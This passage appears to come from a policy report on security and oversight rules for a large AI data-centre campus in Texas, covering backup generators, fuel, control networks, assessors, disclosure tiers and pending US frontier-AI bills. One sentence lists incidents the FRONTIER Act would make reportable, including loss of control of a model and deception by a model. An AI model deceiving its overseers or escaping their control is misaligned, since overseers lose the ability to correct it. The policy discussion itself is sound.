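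In the United Kingdom, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover most of the security questions under one regime. The campus would have roughly 230 MW of computing equipment, far above the Bill's 10 MW threshold for sites used only by their owners. Its regulator could ask about the turbine and pump controls as well as the servers, and would receive incident reports. Requirements for fuel and generator tests would still depend on later regulations or codes, and none of these duties is in force yet.

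### Turning the gaps into requirements

The following list is an inference from the gaps in the Texas example, and none of the proposals described so far contains it. A regulator would have to set the numbers.

| Subject | Possible requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | Carry the full 300 MW for four hours once a year, with the grid disconnected and one turbine off | Readings of load and voltage, and a list of failed starts, from a test that an outsider watched |
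| Fuel | Run all the diesels at full output for 48 hours, with further deliveries under contract | Tank readings, tests of fuel quality, and the supplier's other commitments for the same emergency |
| Separate networks | Allow no route from the office network to the power and cooling controls, except listed ones | An inventory of controllers, the firewall settings and the results of an attempted break-in |
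| Vendors' remote access | Approve each session for a named person, who needs a second form of authentication | A year of session logs, matched to maintenance orders |
| Recovery | Restore the most important services at another site within a stated time | Timed results of a yearly drill, including what failed |
| Incidents | Report serious losses of power, cooling or control within 72 hours, whatever the cause | Reports that an assessor can compare with fault recorders and outage logs |

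The generator test has to use the real load. Operators often test diesels with load banks, large resistors that turn the power into heat. This shows that the engines work, but not that the switchgear will connect them to the computers. One turbine also has to be off during the test. If only the grid were disconnected, the turbines would carry half the site and the diesels would run at only three-quarters of their capacity. The company could save a checkpoint before the test and move its users to another site, which would also serve as a recovery drill.

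A fuel supply contract that promised "resupply within 24 hours" without stating a quantity would be almost worthless, because the site needs so much fuel. At full output the diesels burn about 53,000 litres an hour, or 2.56 million litres over 48 hours. If a road tanker carries 30,000 litres, the site would need a delivery every 34 minutes to sustain that output.

The endurance requirement could also conflict with the air permit. If the turbines were as clean as the Memphis permit requires, running them at full power all year would emit about 58 US tons of nitrogen oxides. Together, the diesels emit about 1.4 tons an hour at the federal limit for emergency engines. The company could run them all for just under 30 hours a year before reaching 100 tons, the usual threshold for a major source. That is easily enough for the yearly test but not for a 48-hour outage. The company would need cleaner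 engines or a major-source permit, and it would be better to find this out before construction.

There is more published advice on separating networks. CyberScoop's *Why ‘secure-by-design’ systems are non-negotiable in the AI era*, an opinion piece by Jeffrey Knight of the security firm InfraShield, recommends separate zones for building management, generators, batteries and the equipment that protects the grid connection. It also recommends one-way links (data diodes) at the main boundaries and a continuously updated inventory of every controller, since an operator cannot isolate equipment it does not know about. Knight's firm works in this field, but there is a relevant precedent. In December 2025, hackers linked to Russia compromised remote controllers and communications gateways at Polish substations and small power plants.

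Diodes would not suit every connection. A diode at the boundary with the utility would let ERCOT see the site's load but would block an electronic order to cut it. The operator could take such orders by telephone or on a terminal with no link to the generators. A rule requiring the operator to list and justify every inward connection would be more practical than a total ban.

An operator would need a year of session logs because an intruder can go unnoticed for months. The American Security Project reports that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, operated for ten months inside a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. An operator that deleted its logs after three months could not have traced how such an intruder got in.

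Incident reports should cover physical intrusions as well as equipment failures. Nobody has a reliable count of these intrusions because, according to the American Security Project, no rule requires data centres to report them to government agencies or the public, so they rarely do.

### Who should check the evidence

There are four main ways to check these requirements.

| Method | Cost | Independence | Speed |
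|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Staff time | None | Days |
| Independent certification | The assessor's fees and the time to prepare | Moderate, because the operator usually chooses and pays the assessor | Weeks or months, if assessors are available |
| Regulator audit | Public money or industry fees | High | Slow, and often years apart |
| Resident inspectors | Salaries at every site | High at first, though inspectors may grow close to the staff | Immediate once in place, but slow to recruit and vet |

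Self-declaration works well enough for facts that outsiders can verify, such as the number of generators. It is weak for network security, where only the company can see the firewall settings.

The bill known as the FRONTIER Act has two measures for making paid assessors more independent, and both would suit generator tests. The July 2026 text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to hire a third party for a yearly audit, and would bar each from having a financial interest in the other beyond payment for the work. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would report each year on whether the organisations that verify the largest developers remain independent of the industry.

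Finding enough assessors may be harder. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. People who can evaluate a model will rarely know much about switchgear, so a site would probably need a second team.

Resident inspectors have gained support in Washington. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes independent examiners inside AI developers, modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. It also cites as a precedent the Defense Department staff who work inside weapons factories. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, called independent monitors within AI companies "one of the most promising suggestions" (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).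 Both proposals mainly address the risks of models, and an examiner at a developer's head office in San Francisco would learn little about a power plant in Texas.

Finding inspectors for the sites would be harder than paying them. If two inspectors cost $600,000 a year between them, that is less than half a percent of the campus's annual electricity bill, which would be about $130 million at $50 a megawatt-hour. But if all of the 79,500 MW of US data-centre load that Brinckman expects by the end of 2027 were at campuses of this size, there would be 265 campuses, and they would need 530 inspectors. DHS has promised to refill only about 600 posts in the whole of CISA.

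A mixture of methods seems best. The operator could declare the basic facts, an outside assessor could watch the yearly test and try to break into the controls, and a regulator could audit a sample of sites and check the assessors' work. Resident inspectors make sense only at the few sites whose model weights a foreign state would most want to steal.

### What the bills in Congress would add

Three bills before Congress in early December 2026 would regulate frontier AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills apply to developers and models, and affect data centres only indirectly.

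The July text of the FRONTIER Act is the most detailed on security. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million. They would have to publish a framework that includes cybersecurity measures to protect model weights from unauthorised changes or transfer. That could extend to physical security at the server halls, such as locks, but is unlikely to extend to the backup diesel generators. A data-centre landlord that trained no models would have no duties.

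The same text defines four kinds of critical safety incident: tampering with or theft of the weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and certain kinds of deception by a model. An attack that stopped the cooling pumps but left the weights alone would not fit any of them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the July version shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days in an earlier draft to 72 hours. That version would also create a public register of large developers. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, which now sets no binding federal safety standards and no longer overrides stronger state laws.

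Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations for checks.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes further and is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers over dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues add that government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and that CAISI could set limits on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Those inputs presumably include computing power, so CAISI might be able to restrict how much of the Texas campus the company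 used for training, but it would have no particular reason to ask about generators. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months, so not until mid-2028 even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

A separate bill would apply to the sites themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) reports that Barragán and Representative Don Beyer want AI data centres above 50 MW to report their environmental footprint to the EPA every year. The Texas campus would qualify. If the reports covered generator exhaust, they could replace some of the information the public would lose if states stopped publishing emissions from minor sources.

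### Openness and secrecy

Residents and grid planners need facts about the campus's generators, but operators are partly right that detailed information about the power supply would help an attacker.

A company may have commercial reasons to keep the terms of a power contract private, but it should have to justify that secrecy on commercial grounds, not security grounds. In October 2026, Alabama adopted new policies for contracts between data centres and Alabama Power, the state's largest electric utility. *Alabama's New Data Center Rules Still Leave Customers in the Dark* (Pillion, 2026) found that nearly all observers considered the policies an improvement, but several groups objected to what is still kept secret in the contracts. "The numbers that matter most are still secret," said Monika Gerhart of a regional renewable-energy trade group.

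FERC's existing rules on critical energy infrastructure information protect specific engineering or design details that could help someone plan an attack and that are exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act. They do not protect information that simply gives a site's general location. People with a legitimate need can see protected material if they agree to keep it confidential.

Applying this test to the Texas campus suggests three tiers of disclosure. The public could see the number and capacity of the generators, their permitted and actual running hours, their emissions and the date of the last full-load test. The utility and ERCOT would also receive the UPS settings, the current fuel level and how long the site takes to return to the grid. Network diagrams and the results of attempted break-ins would stay on site, where an assessor could read them without taking copies.

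Fuel is a difficult case because a saboteur who knows the size of the tanks can work out how long to keep the site cut off. A 1986 US right-to-know law already offers a compromise. Companies must report large stores of hazardous chemicals, including diesel, to emergency planners and the local fire department. The public can ask for the reports, but the owner can have the exact location of the tanks withheld. The campus would hold several hundred times the reporting threshold, so it would be hard to justify keeping its total fuel secret.

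Failed tests are even harder to disclose safely. If the company announced that a third of its diesel generators had not started, it would reveal a weakness that might take weeks to repair. Publishing the result after a fixed delay, such as 90 days, would give the company time to fix the fault without letting it hide a poor record.

Tiered disclosure also has weaknesses. Companies may mark too much as confidential. FERC limits this by having its designations expire within five years unless it renews them, and the July FRONTIER Act would make developers justify what they redact. An official can also narrow the public tier later. In 2014, the Texas attorney general's office allowed a state agency to withhold the chemical inventories it held because of the risk of terrorism, so residents had to ask each company instead.

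FERC's rules would not settle the matter in Texas, because they protect information that federal agencies hold, and under Senate Bill 6, generator data goes to the utility and ERCOT. Texas would need to write its own tiers, and it has room to do so because the law does not address whether generator data is confidential.

### Duplication and delay

Operators can fairly object that they would have to answer to too many authorities. The American Security Project supports federal standards, but it too argues that overlapping rules slow construction and concentrate the market among fewer companies. If someone stole model weights from the Texas campus through its building network, the company might eventually have to report the theft to CISA, the Commerce Department and the European Commission.

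The best reply to the complaint about duplication is to collect evidence once and share it. A single yearly test could give the air agency the running hours, ERCOT the fall in grid demand, and customers the number of failed starts. CIRCIA already allows something similar for incidents, since a company need not report to CISA if it has sent substantially similar information to another federal agency in a similar time and the two agencies have an agreement. But sharing evidence would require common definitions, and the authorities' size thresholds still differ. NERC proposes to register sites from 50 MW, Texas regulates new ones above 75 MW, and the federal order on faster permits starts above 100 MW. Until the authorities agree on what they are measuring, the complaint is justified.

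The objection about delay is weaker. The American Security Project calls limited power supply the biggest constraint on construction, and reports that about 60 percent of the capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026. A four-hour test would add little to that delay. Separate control networks cost far less to include at the design stage than to add after a site has opened, so early rules would save operators money.

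A shortage of assessors could still delay the opening of a finished site. One answer is to let the site open on the operator's own declaration and require the witnessed test within six months. The risk is that a provisional arrangement lasts longer than intended, as DataOne's "temporary" generators in Vineland show. Permission to operate on a declaration should therefore lapse automatically if the operator misses the deadline.
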